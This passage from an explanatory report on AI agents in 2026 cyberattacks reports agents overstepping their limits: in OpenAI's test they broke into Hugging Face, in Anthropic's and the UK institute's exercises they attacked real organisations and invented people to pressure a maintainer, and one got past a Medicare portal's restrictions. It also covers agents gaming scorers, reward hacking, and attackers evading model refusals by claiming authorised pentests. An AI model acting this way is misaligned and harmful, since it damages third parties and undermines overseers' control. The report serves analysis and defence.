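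NorForge estimated that the campaign's model use cost about $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in, but TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that nobody has confirmed this from a bill. The hacker seems to have combined Claude Code with a cheap model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Fagerland inferred this from the name of a software component, and NorForge could not confirm the exact set-up. TechRadar gives the 23-hour average for all attempts, including those where the agents gave up, whereas Reuters and Help Net Security give it for successful break-ins only.

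Amazon's security team described a smaller Cairn operation in more detail. According to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026), on 8 September an attacker with apparent links to China gave the agents a list of addresses at East Asian universities and told them to gain control of a machine. At one university, the agents worked on a single server for about 16 hours without success. They compiled some 80 real usernames from staff directories and research papers, then spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of names and passwords, but none worked. They finally found a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program and began placing files on the server about 11 minutes later.

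No one told the agents what to try next during that day of failures. Many human attackers would have moved on to an easier target. The operator did step in for one session, when he gave the agents a route into a second university that ran the same software and told them to attack other machines there. Amazon believes he had opened this route using the flaw the agents discovered at the first university.

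The Cairn attackers described by Unit 42, probably one person or a small team gathering intelligence for China, ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September. The operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. The attackers seem to have compared models as they went, and they used a stronger model for a second attempt on targets that had withstood a cheaper DeepSeek model. Dividing the work between agents this way saves money, because the expensive model is used only where the cheaper one has failed.

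Other attackers combine whole frameworks. The Israeli company Gambit Security reconstructed a campaign in which the operator used Cairn and two other open-source frameworks against online retailers. Help Net Security reports at least 27 companies breached and over 600,000 card records stolen, while Reuters reports 25 companies. The attackers also planted programs that copied customers' card details as they paid. Panwar, of the security company CloudSEK, describes another operator who ran a fleet of commercial and open-source coding agents in two campaigns, one against vulnerable systems anywhere on the internet and the other against cryptocurrency organisations.

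Trend Micro reported an operator with 44 agents. That number is a poor measure of how dangerous he was, because a framework can start another copy of the same model whenever there is another task to do. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that in October CrowdStrike compared four attackers, two with sophisticated frameworks and two with simple ones. The two with simple frameworks still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded that engineering was not the main obstacle to running such a campaign on a large scale, so attackers who can't build an elaborate system of planners and workers may still succeed.

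### Several intrusions steered by one person

The Cairn hacker could mostly leave his agents alone, but an attacker who cares which organisation he gets into and what he takes has more reason to watch them. In the ARTEX campaigns, one person could follow several intrusions at once and step in when one required a decision he wanted to make himself.

Vapor Panda, a hacking group that CrowdStrike links to China, started using ARTEX on 17 October 2026. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) says the group ran it with DeepSeek and a second commercial model. Over 11 days, a single ARTEX controller attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. A main agent passed work to planners and workers, which tried several routes into a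 network at once and moved to another when one failed. CrowdStrike, quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, says this probably lets one operator try more techniques on more targets than by hand.

Recovered transcripts show the operator intervening in Chinese, through messages that the framework labelled as human instructions. Sometimes he told the agents what to look for, such as the passwords of network administrators or a list of the machines that ran security software. To get into a Greek government body, he gave an agent a file taken from its mail server in 2022, which contained digital keys that apparently nobody had changed since. The keys let the agent read mailboxes, and in one of them it found settings that helped it reach the internal network. Probably few people would have had the patience to go through a four-year-old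 file like this for every target.

According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while with ARTEX the number could exceed 1,500. The operator could change the attack's direction, but he cannot have reviewed every command. Between his messages, the agents took hundreds of steps that he may never have looked at.

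Microsoft observed similar speeds in a separate group, Storm-0940, which it considers aligned with the Chinese state. The group went from first targeting an organisation to holding privileged access in under three hours. One run of password guessing produced more than 151,000 failed logins, at up to 2,900 a minute. In another ARTEX case, within five minutes an agent found a password-like secret in public software code and used it to take data from a company's cloud storage.

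Criminals use the same framework. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes a campaign in which an attacker stole data from South Korean financial institutions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* adds that he used ARTEX mainly to find weaknesses and get in, then asked Claude to help him find chat groups where he might sell the stolen data. The attacker himself connected the break-in to the attempt to sell the data. Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people and Yegaram Savings Bank one affecting 40,000, but CrowdStrike had not confirmed how many organisations he had attacked.

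South Korean police have also arrested a ring that used ARTEX. CrowdStrike thought its own suspect was probably one individual based in China, and it is unclear whether he was connected to the ring. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*, Meyers told reporters that the campaign against the banks was separate from Vapor Panda's. The two operators used the same free tool for quite different purposes.

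Specialists disagree about how independent the agents in these campaigns were. Fagerland regards his Cairn case as proof that agents can carry out a complex intrusion from start to finish without human intervention. Rohit Nambiar, of Google's threat intelligence group, said after the Vapor Panda campaign that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking. He also dismissed the attackers as unsophisticated, though Meyers considers them sophisticated. Part of the disagreement about independence may be over what counts as human intervention, since Fagerland excludes the hacker's opening instruction and a stricter observer might include it. Google's analysts have since reported the intrusion, mentioned earlier, that they believe had no human involved at any stage.

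### False reports, failed attempts and open control panels

An agent that falsely reports success wastes its operator's time, and the problem grows with the number of agents he runs. An operator with 200 targets cannot check every claim unless he has a quick test. NorForge used such a test on a hardware retailer's site, where it opened the address the agent had given and found the planted program. This appears to be the only break-in that NorForge confirmed itself. For the large company with the hidden control panel, the only evidence Clubic mentions is the agents' own statement.

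Researchers who take their figures from an attacker's control panel may also be relying on the agents' own assessments of their work. The figure of more than 100 companies is probably not far wrong, since several victims confirmed break-ins when Reuters asked, but a count based on the victims' own systems would be more reliable.

Success rates vary more than one might expect:

| Campaign | Targets attempted | Targets breached | Strength of the evidence |
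|---|---|---|---|
| **Cairn, against online shops** | Over 1,200 sites | Sites of over 100 companies | NorForge confirmed one; some victims acknowledged others |
| **Cairn, against chosen organisations** | At least 19 | 10 | Unit 42 found unauthorised access or data theft |
| **ARTEX, Vapor Panda** | Over 200 organisations | 9 confirmed, about 140 likely | CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside 9 and counts the rest partly on moderate confidence |

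In the shop campaign the agents failed against roughly nine in ten targets. NorForge found a similar average across the three clusters it studied, though Fagerland cautions that the clusters had different tasks. The attackers Unit 42 described got into about half of their targets. They had chosen each target individually, knew some passwords beforehand in at least one case, and returned with a better model when the first attempt failed. The Vapor Panda figures are the hardest to use because they range from nine breaches out of 200, a poor result, to 140, an extraordinary one, depending on how far one trusts CrowdStrike's judgement about the other 131.

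An attacker may tolerate a low success rate if each attempt costs a few dollars. Failed attempts can also help the defender, because these attacks are conspicuous. By default, ARTEX does nothing to conceal its activity. It sends bursts of varied requests, retries immediately and moves between stages of an attack faster than a person could. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in November that such frameworks "trade stealth for speed", but warned that future ones may be built to be quiet. An operator who slowed his agents down to avoid detection would lose some of the advantage of using them, though a patient spy might accept that.

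The attackers also made elementary mistakes. Fagerland could watch the Cairn attacks because the operators had put their control panels on the internet without a password. Amazon also found its case through an open Cairn panel. CrowdStrike identified the attacker in South Korea through folders he had left open. They held records of his Claude Code sessions, including one in which he had typed where he lived. The operator in CloudSEK's case had published his entire working folder, including his tools and the data he had stolen.

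Such carelessness creates a second danger for the victims. NorForge's open panels contained hundreds of passwords and other secrets, and a scan confirmed that 11% of those it detected still worked. Anyone who found a panel could have copied these secrets. The panels also displayed controls for stopping an attack, adding false information or sending the agents to a different target. The researchers didn't test whether these controls worked without authorization. If they did, a stranger could have taken over the agents.

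Much of the public evidence about agentic intrusions comes from attackers who failed to conceal their operations. An operator who protects his control panel and runs an open-weight model on his own computers leaves neither an open server for researchers to find nor records with an AI company. His victims could still detect him, but they would see only the effects on their own systems and might not be able to tell how many agents he used or how often he intervened. The documented cases may therefore make attackers look more careless than they usually are.

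## What agents change in the cost and volume of cybercrime

Criminals who break into computers for money have to earn more from their victims than they spend on attacking them. AI agents cut that spending, mainly by replacing hours of skilled work. How much crime increases depends on whether criminals can turn the extra break-ins into money, which most published counts of AI-related attacks don't measure.

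### The attacker's sum

An attacker's expected profit from one target is the chance of success times the value he obtains, minus the cost of the attempt and the expected cost of being caught:

expected profit = p × V − c − k

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, V is the money he gains if it does, and c is the cost of the attempt. The last term, k, is the chance that the attempt gets him caught, multiplied by the loss he would suffer if caught. He pays c and risks arrest whether or not the attempt succeeds, so p multiplies only V.

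The attempt breaks even when p × V equals c + k. Dividing both sides by p gives the break-even value of a target:

V = (c + k) ÷ p

On average, attackers profit only from targets worth more than the average cost of a successful attack. An attacker who can afford a thousand attempts can rely on that average, but one who can afford only five may run out of money before his first success.

Attacks designed for a particular victim were expensive for a long time. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that a shortage of skilled people limited attackers to a few valuable targets or to generic automated attacks on everybody. With agents, criminals can make tailored attempts on thousands of targets and still profit even if most attempts fail. An agent that sometimes invents results is also less of a problem for a criminal than for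 an ordinary business, because the criminal can move on to the next victim.

### Fifty dollars a break-in

The Cairn campaign against online shops provides real figures for the formula. The hacker spent an estimated $5,000 on model use and tried about 1,200 sites, or about $4 an attempt. He got into about 100 of them, a success rate of about 8%. If we ignore the risk of arrest, the break-even value is $4.17 ÷ 0.083, or about $50, the same as $5,000 divided by 100 break-ins. The Ritz Herald's *One Hacker, $5,000, More Than 100 Breaches* reports NorForge's own estimates of about $5 per task, failures included, and a success rate of around 10%. These also give $50, but they come from the same data, so they don't independently confirm the result.

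For comparison, suppose the hacker had paid a freelancer $50 an hour to spend eight hours on each site. These figures are invented. Each attempt would have cost $400, and at the same success rate, each successful one would have had to bring in $4,800 for him to break even, nearly a hundred times as much. He would also have needed $480,000 to try every site.

A break-in can cost more than fifty dollars. iTnews reports that one ARTEX intrusion used 1.4 billion tokens, which would cost $140 at ten cents per million tokens and $1,400 at a dollar per million. A patient attack on a well-defended organisation can therefore cost far more than an attempt on a small shop, though it would still be much cheaper than hiring a team of specialists.

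The $50 also covers only model use. The hacker needed servers for his control panels, and he had to set up the software, choose the targets and check what the agents reported. Most importantly, a "success" in these figures means the agents got into a website, and that website, like SharkNinja's product support site, may have held nothing worth stealing. If one in ten break-ins produced something he could sell, model use would cost $500 per useful break-in.

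The expected cost of being caught could be larger than all of this. Suppose that each attempt carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of arrest, and that arrest would cost the hacker the equivalent of $500,000. Then k is $50 per attempt, twelve times the model cost, and the break-even value rises from $50 to $650. Over 1,200 attempts, his chance of being caught would be about 11%. These figures are invented too, and k may be close to zero for someone whose own country will not arrest him for robbing foreigners. But cheaper models don't reduce k, so the risk of arrest becomes a larger part of a criminal's costs as attempts get cheaper. An agent that makes a lot of noise on a victim's network is easier to block, which lowers p, but the noise raises k only if somebody identifies the person behind the agent.

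Better defences do little to deter attackers when attempts are this cheap. If shops improved their security until only 1% of attempts succeeded, the break-even value would be only about $420, so many shops would still be worth attacking. But the improvement would prevent seven of every eight break-ins.

### Who pays for the tokens, and who becomes a target

CrowdStrike concluded in October that the main barrier to a large agentic campaign is the attacker's token budget, according to Geller. Some attackers have found a way round this barrier. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) describes records that Amazon's decoy systems captured from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. In the most prominent campaign, the attackers stole keys, the codes that let a program use a paid AI model, and ran their agents on the victims' accounts to search for more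 keys. The owners of the stolen keys pay for the model use in such an operation, so it costs the attacker almost nothing.

A lower break-even value lets criminals profit from victims who used to be too small to target. Conor Sherman of Sysdig told Axios that criminals now "take shots at a goal that historically they might not have gone after". Zhuo and colleagues expect obscure software to become a target too. Attackers concentrated on popular programs because finding a flaw takes about the same work however many companies use the program. If an agent can do that work for a few dollars, even a program with ten users may be worth attacking.

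Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, thinks this is a particular problem for medium-sized firms, which often have nobody watching their systems at night. He cites a survey by the European Union's cybersecurity agency in which 57% of small and medium-sized businesses said a security problem could well put them out of business. A criminal might make a few hundred dollars from such a firm and still bankrupt it. The harm to victims can therefore be much larger than V, and cheaper attacks may do a lot of damage even where the criminals earn little.

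### What stays scarce when break-ins become cheap

Access to a hundred companies does not by itself earn a thief any money. Gambit Security reconstructed a campaign in which, Help Net Security reports, attackers stole 600,000 card records, or about 22,000 per company. Even at a hypothetical ten cents a record, each company's records would sell for over $2,000, far more than the break-in cost. But the attackers would need to find buyers for all 600,000 records, and the buyers would need to use the cards before the banks cancelled them. The price also falls if many thieves offer stolen cards at once.

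A victim pays a ransom only if he believes that the criminal will restore the files or keep them private, and somebody has to persuade him of that. The money then has to reach the criminal without leading the police to him, which usually requires accounts in other people's names and helpers who take a share. An agent can open a conversation with a victim, but it can't easily recruit a trustworthy money launderer. Global Initiative has noted that criminals used to specialise, with some breaking in and selling the access to others. Cheap agents replace much of the work of breaking in, and leave the criminals who buy the access with about as much work as they can handle.

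Suppose a gang has enough negotiators and launderers for ten extortions a month. Without AI agents, it breaks into ten companies, which pay $50,000 each. With agents, it breaks into a hundred and extorts the ten richest, which pay $200,000 each. Break-ins rise tenfold and the gang's income fourfold, but the same number of companies pay a ransom. The other ninety still have to investigate the intrusion and repair their systems, and the gang can sell access to those systems or come back later. Harm therefore rises in this example, but less than tenfold.

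Some of these limits may loosen. Negotiation is probably the easiest of the three to automate, since CTV News reports that criminals already use agents for the first round of talks with extortion victims. The doubtful bitcoin address in the JadePuffer attack shows what can go wrong, though.

Criminals can also make money without a buyer or a negotiator. SiliconANGLE reports that an intruder took over a technology company's rented computers and used them to mine about $41,000 worth of the cryptocurrency Monero. Spies and saboteurs don't need to sell anything either. Storm-0940, for example, used ARTEX to attack customers of one backup service, ConnectWise Cloud Backup. According to the FBI, this gave it access to more than 2,250 downstream organisations. A count of attacks would not capture most of the difference between that intrusion and one at a small shop.

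### What the published figures measure

The widely quoted figures all count different things. CrowdStrike's monthly numbers come from statements by its executives and staff. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026), The Vanguard USA (2026) and *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted* (Thoelcke, 2026) reported these statements between September and December. The figures from IBM and the FBI appear in the CTV News article.

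| Figure | What it counts | Period | How it could rise without extra harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CrowdStrike: about 26** | Adversaries that use agents | 30 days, roughly August 2026 | Known groups adopt agents |
| **CrowdStrike: about 45** | Agentic attacks, by criminals and states | September 2026 | Attackers replace manual work with agents, or analysts recognise agents more often |
| **CrowdStrike: 126** | Agentic attacks, by criminals and states | October 2026, to about the 29th | As for September |
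| **CrowdStrike: almost half** | Share of tracked attacks that were AI-assisted | The month before 2 December 2026 | Attackers use AI for small tasks such as writing an email |
| **IBM: one in four** | Share of data breaches "driven by AI" | February 2025 to March 2026 | Attackers use AI in breaches they would have committed anyway |
| **FBI: over $893 million** | Americans' losses to AI-related scams | 2025 | Swindlers use AI in frauds that would have worked without it |

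Only the September and October figures in the table can be compared directly. They show agentic attacks nearly tripling in a month, from 45 to 126. The August figure of 26 counts attackers instead of attacks, so the three figures do not form a trend. The November figure is a share, and "AI-assisted" is a much looser term than "agentic", which CrowdStrike's October report used only for campaigns in which agents make decisions and execute commands.

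It is also unclear what CrowdStrike counts as one attack. It counted 126 attacks for the whole month, fewer than Vapor Panda's roughly 140 likely victims. The company may count a campaign against many victims as a few attacks, or leave out the victims it is less sure of. Either way, the October figure can't be read as a number of victims.

Part of the increase may come from better detection. Microsoft and CrowdStrike published their first descriptions of ARTEX attacks in October, so analysts then knew what to look for. CrowdStrike also sees mainly attacks on its own customers. Thoelcke notes that its recurring revenue grew by 27% over the year, and if it now protects more computers, it will see more attacks even if the rate per computer stays the same. George Kurtz, its chief executive, gave the November figure in a television interview about the company's results, and nobody has checked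 it independently. He also said that toolkits such as ARTEX worry him more than rogue agents. He may be right, but CrowdStrike sells protection against both.

The FBI's alert of 13 November reports more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels that anyone could reach from the internet in early November. Some may belong to security testers working with their clients' consent, and the count misses careful criminals, who would not leave a panel open. Still, it shows that the tool spread widely within about four months of its publication.

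IBM's one-in-four figure is the share of breaches in which attackers used AI, so it doesn't show whether AI increased the number of breaches. If attackers used AI in 25 of 100 breaches one year and 75 of 100 the next, the share would triple but the number of victims would stay the same. The figure also covers a period that ended before the autumn's agentic campaigns, so it provides little evidence about them.

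The FBI's $893 million does measure harm, since people lost that money. But it covers scams, such as a phone call in a relative's cloned voice, and is not an estimate of what agents steal by breaking into computers. Not all of it is extra harm, either. A pensioner who lost $20,000 to a cloned voice might have lost the same sum to a good human impersonator, or might have hung up. The figure may also be too low, because many victims never learn that an AI wrote the messages or spoke on the phone. It is probably best read as the amount lost in frauds where somebody noticed AI, which is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the losses AI caused.

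### More crime, or the same crime with new tools

CrowdStrike's figures are the best evidence that attackers mostly switched tools rather than attacking more. Operations by adversaries that use AI rose by 89% in 2025, according to CrowdStrike (2026). But SiliconANGLE reports that in the company's latest annual review, total intrusion activity rose by only about 4%, compared with 27% a year earlier, even though the count now included automated attacks.

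If groups using AI were responsible for 10 of every 100 intrusions at the start, an 89% rise would take them to about 19. If the total rose only to 104, everyone else's intrusions must have fallen from 90 to about 85. That is roughly what one would expect if existing criminals were changing their methods. But the 10% share is hypothetical, and the two growth figures cover different periods. The 89% is for calendar year 2025, while the annual review uses CrowdStrike's private data from July 2025 to June 2026, according to the company's note on its method.

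Both figures therefore cover only the period before autumn 2026, when ARTEX and Cairn came into wide use. The evidence since then points more towards additional break-ins. Most firms in the Reuters survey saw an increase, and Kurtz says that companies without an existing contract now have to wait for help after an attack. A change of tools alone would not cause such waits unless each case also took longer to investigate.

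Agents probably had little effect on the total number of intrusions before mid-2026 and have probably raised it since. It is still unknown whether criminals are taking much more money. Finding out would require monthly figures for ransoms paid, money stolen and repair costs, collected the same way whether or not the attacker used AI. A large rise in break-ins with flat losses would suggest that buyers, launderers and negotiators are still the bottleneck.

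### How long criminals wait for strong models

The strongest models are usually closed, meaning they run only on their developer's computers. A criminal can try to get past the developer's safeguards or wait until an open-weight model is good enough.

The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. If a closed model first managed some part of an intrusion in January, an equally capable open-weight model would follow between May and August. Its developer could not withdraw it from people who had already downloaded it. The estimate covers only two models' performance on tests, and a single strong open-weight release could shorten the gap.

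A criminal who wants to run such a model himself may wait longer than that. Walton, of Expel, told Axios that open models still require considerable expertise and computing power, and that hackers were therefore more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT. According to the FBI's November alert, however, ARTEX users mostly chose Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. Both accounts may be correct, because ARTEX users are only some hackers, and they can rent an open-weight model over the internet without running it themselves.

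The FBI attributes the choice of DeepSeek to its price and its lack of visible safeguards once a user describes the job as penetration testing. In the 25 Cairn operations that Unit 42 studied, the attackers used DeepSeek models for 12 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.2, for 13. They claimed in an added paragraph that every job was authorised, and the framework produced a file for each operation with a statement that the client had approved it. According to Help Net Security, none of the models refused.

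By the same sum, many criminals may not wait for the best model. If we ignore the risk of arrest, the break-even value of a target is c ÷ p, so a model that costs a tenth as much to run and succeeds half as often breaks even on targets worth a fifth as much. That makes the cheaper model the better choice for mass attacks on small shops. The four to seven months matter more for well-defended targets, where a weak model may never get in however often it tries.

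An underground market serves buyers who can't or don't want to do this work themselves. Meredith Burkart of the security company Halcyon told Axios that sellers there offer "jailbroken" closed models, which have been tricked into ignoring their refusal training, as well as their own models and ready-made hacking tools. Open-weight models are easier to alter permanently. Zhuo and colleagues note that further training on a small set of examples can remove their safe behaviour. Stolen accounts are also for sale. In early 2025 somebody on a hacking forum claimed to have 20 million OpenAI accounts, according to Global Initiative, which thinks malware on users' computers probably collected them.

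Koch calls this kind of trade "capability packaging". He expects many petty criminals to buy the results of expertise as a service without becoming expert hackers themselves. He forecast that in 18 to 36 months, criminal services would package the work of agents so that more attackers could run attacks with many steps. By November the FBI was warning that ARTEX already let people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once.

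## How agents exceed their instructions, and what loss of control would further require

Criminals use AI agents to break into computers deliberately, but in 2026 agents also broke into systems without being asked, while working on tasks that AI companies had set for legitimate reasons. None of these unrequested break-ins was a loss of control in the strict sense, but they are the best evidence so far of how one might begin.

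### How a boundary becomes an obstacle

An agent is only useful if it doesn't give up too easily. When a train website returns an error, a good office agent tries another site. When a login is refused, the model receives a similar line of text indicating that its last action failed. Most people would recognize the first as a fault and the second as a prohibition. An agent has to infer the difference, and its training may have rewarded it for getting past both.

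Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the model gets the right result by a forbidden method and the grader doesn't detect it, training makes that method more likely too. Researchers call this reward hacking.

In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gives examples from its own training runs. In one, an agent was told to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and got a good score. In another, an agent was told to create a social media post with a particular update time, on a site that had no function for setting the time. It gave itself administrator rights on its machine, changed the time from there and was also rewarded.

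The second task could not be completed by the intended route. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but its training runs are so large that some broken tasks remain. If the grader gives credit only for a finished task, an agent that stops and reports the problem gets none, while one that searches more widely sometimes succeeds. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the Hugging Face attack. It also points out that developers often want agents to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide what to penalize.

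### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack on a practice target. To pass, an agent had to use one specified flaw to retrieve hidden data, called the "flag". From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran the test with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep separate.

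Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

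The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks had no solution, because the specified flaw doesn't always allow an attack. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

On 8 July, agents with impossible tasks began leaving messages for each other in a shared internal system. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent with a large remaining computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments, much as the supervisor agent in a criminal's framework does, though no person had given it that role. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it.

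The agents marked some messages STOP or VETO to avoid interfering with each other's work. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might help the others. One agent was reluctant at first to throw away its remaining budget, but then wrote that the information would be valuable to many and that its own chances were already poor.

METR often writes that the agents "believed" or "wanted" something. These words are shorthand for what the agents wrote in their reasoning (the text a model produces before it acts) and what they then did.

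Early accounts said the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, and OpenAI's report also describes a search for solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had found a way to produce the flags within hours, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified flaw, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags, and the attack was unnecessary even for cheating.

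The evidence on motive is less clear than this summary suggests. The investigators examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60, and solutions or other attempts for about 30. An AI model did the sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it carefully. Most agents apparently had both motives, so the disagreement with OpenAI is about which mattered more.

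Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the practice target. Another acknowledged the same limit but carried on, citing "task impossible, peers doing it". Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. At least one refused because it considered the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

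Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July an alert showed OpenAI unusual activity inside its research systems. On 20 July, nine days after the main attack began, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

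Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May, and an internal team noticed some of the messages later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in an earlier ExploitGym run. The staff on call traced the activity and advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July the agents' traffic brought down the internal system. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. A day later the agents were exchanging messages again.

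The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential details. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they state otherwise. A more serious weakness is that the three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than their findings about motive.

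### Anthropic, the UK institute and Medicare

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which its Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. In fact they had access, because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that supplied the test environment. The models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

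In the most serious incident, the model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took passwords and accessed several hundred rows of the company's data. The model eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In the second incident, the model Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. Early on it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that everything was simulated, partly because the machines showed the year as 2026. An internal research model caused the third incident and stopped by itself when it concluded that its target was real.

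The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access for a hacking exercise, and its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These numbers are too small for a firm comparison between the models, especially as the runs were not independent: one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used.

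In the worst of these cases, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. That fault explains only part of the behaviour, since agents also exceeded their scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

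The Medicare case is worrying for a different reason, because the agent's task had nothing to do with hacking. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicines in Australia. When a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information, the agent got round the restriction and read files that were not public. These contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

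TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the break-in to 18 June. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August while searching for misaligned behaviour, and told the Australian government on 10 September by writing to a public mailbox. OpenAI attributed the last month of delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government would also examine why its own systems had not detected the break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on emails and texts, reports delays in Canberra too.

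| Incident | When it happened | When the agents' operator noticed | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** | 11 to 13 July | 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection | Hugging Face detected it itself and announced it on 16 July; OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July |
| **Anthropic's three organisations** | From April | 24 July | Anthropic contacted the organisations from 27 July and published on 30 July |
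| **UK AI Security Institute** | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | By 5 August |
| **Medicare portal** | 18 June | 11 August, after 54 days | The government on 10 September, after 84 days; the public about two weeks later |

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions either. Like Medicare, they found out only because the company running the agent looked through old records and told them.

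### What switching off the safeguards excuses

The safeguards missing from the hacking tests were mainly classifiers, which detect and block dangerous use of a model. The companies and AISI left them out to measure the most that a model could do. OpenAI has since found that its models can be over 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure when they run with the software and standing instructions that its customers get. It also says that an automatic reviewer available to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in them. But AISI also reports no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests, which fits Meyers's reassurance to ordinary users.

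The missing filters do not explain why the agents tried to do these things. Filters can stop a harmful action, but training is supposed to make a model less likely to attempt one. Anthropic's models had been through their usual safety training. Neither OpenAI's research model nor GPT-5.6 Sol was a "helpful-only" model, which developers train to comply with any request. The agent in the Medicare case had not been told to hack anything, so such an instruction cannot explain why it strayed.

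The filters would probably have caught most of these actions because they looked like hacking. They would be less useful against an agent that exceeded its permissions in a way that didn't look like hacking, as the haulage firm's agent did.

Whoever turns off the safeguards takes on more responsibility for containment. Anthropic accepts this, saying that such tests are safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough. Out-Law notes that the agents had not been told what they must not do online. AISI had assumed that models with safety training might not need such instructions. Clearer instructions might well have helped, but at Hugging Face many agents could state the limits of their task and ignored them anyway.

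### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Journalists soon began calling these agents "rogue". Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, used the word for OpenAI's models, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* used it for the British tests. As mentioned earlier, Schneier objects that the word takes the blame off the people who gave the agents their instructions. Willison (2026) avoided it by writing that the UK institute had "accidentally attacked other companies", which names the institute as the attacker rather than its agents.

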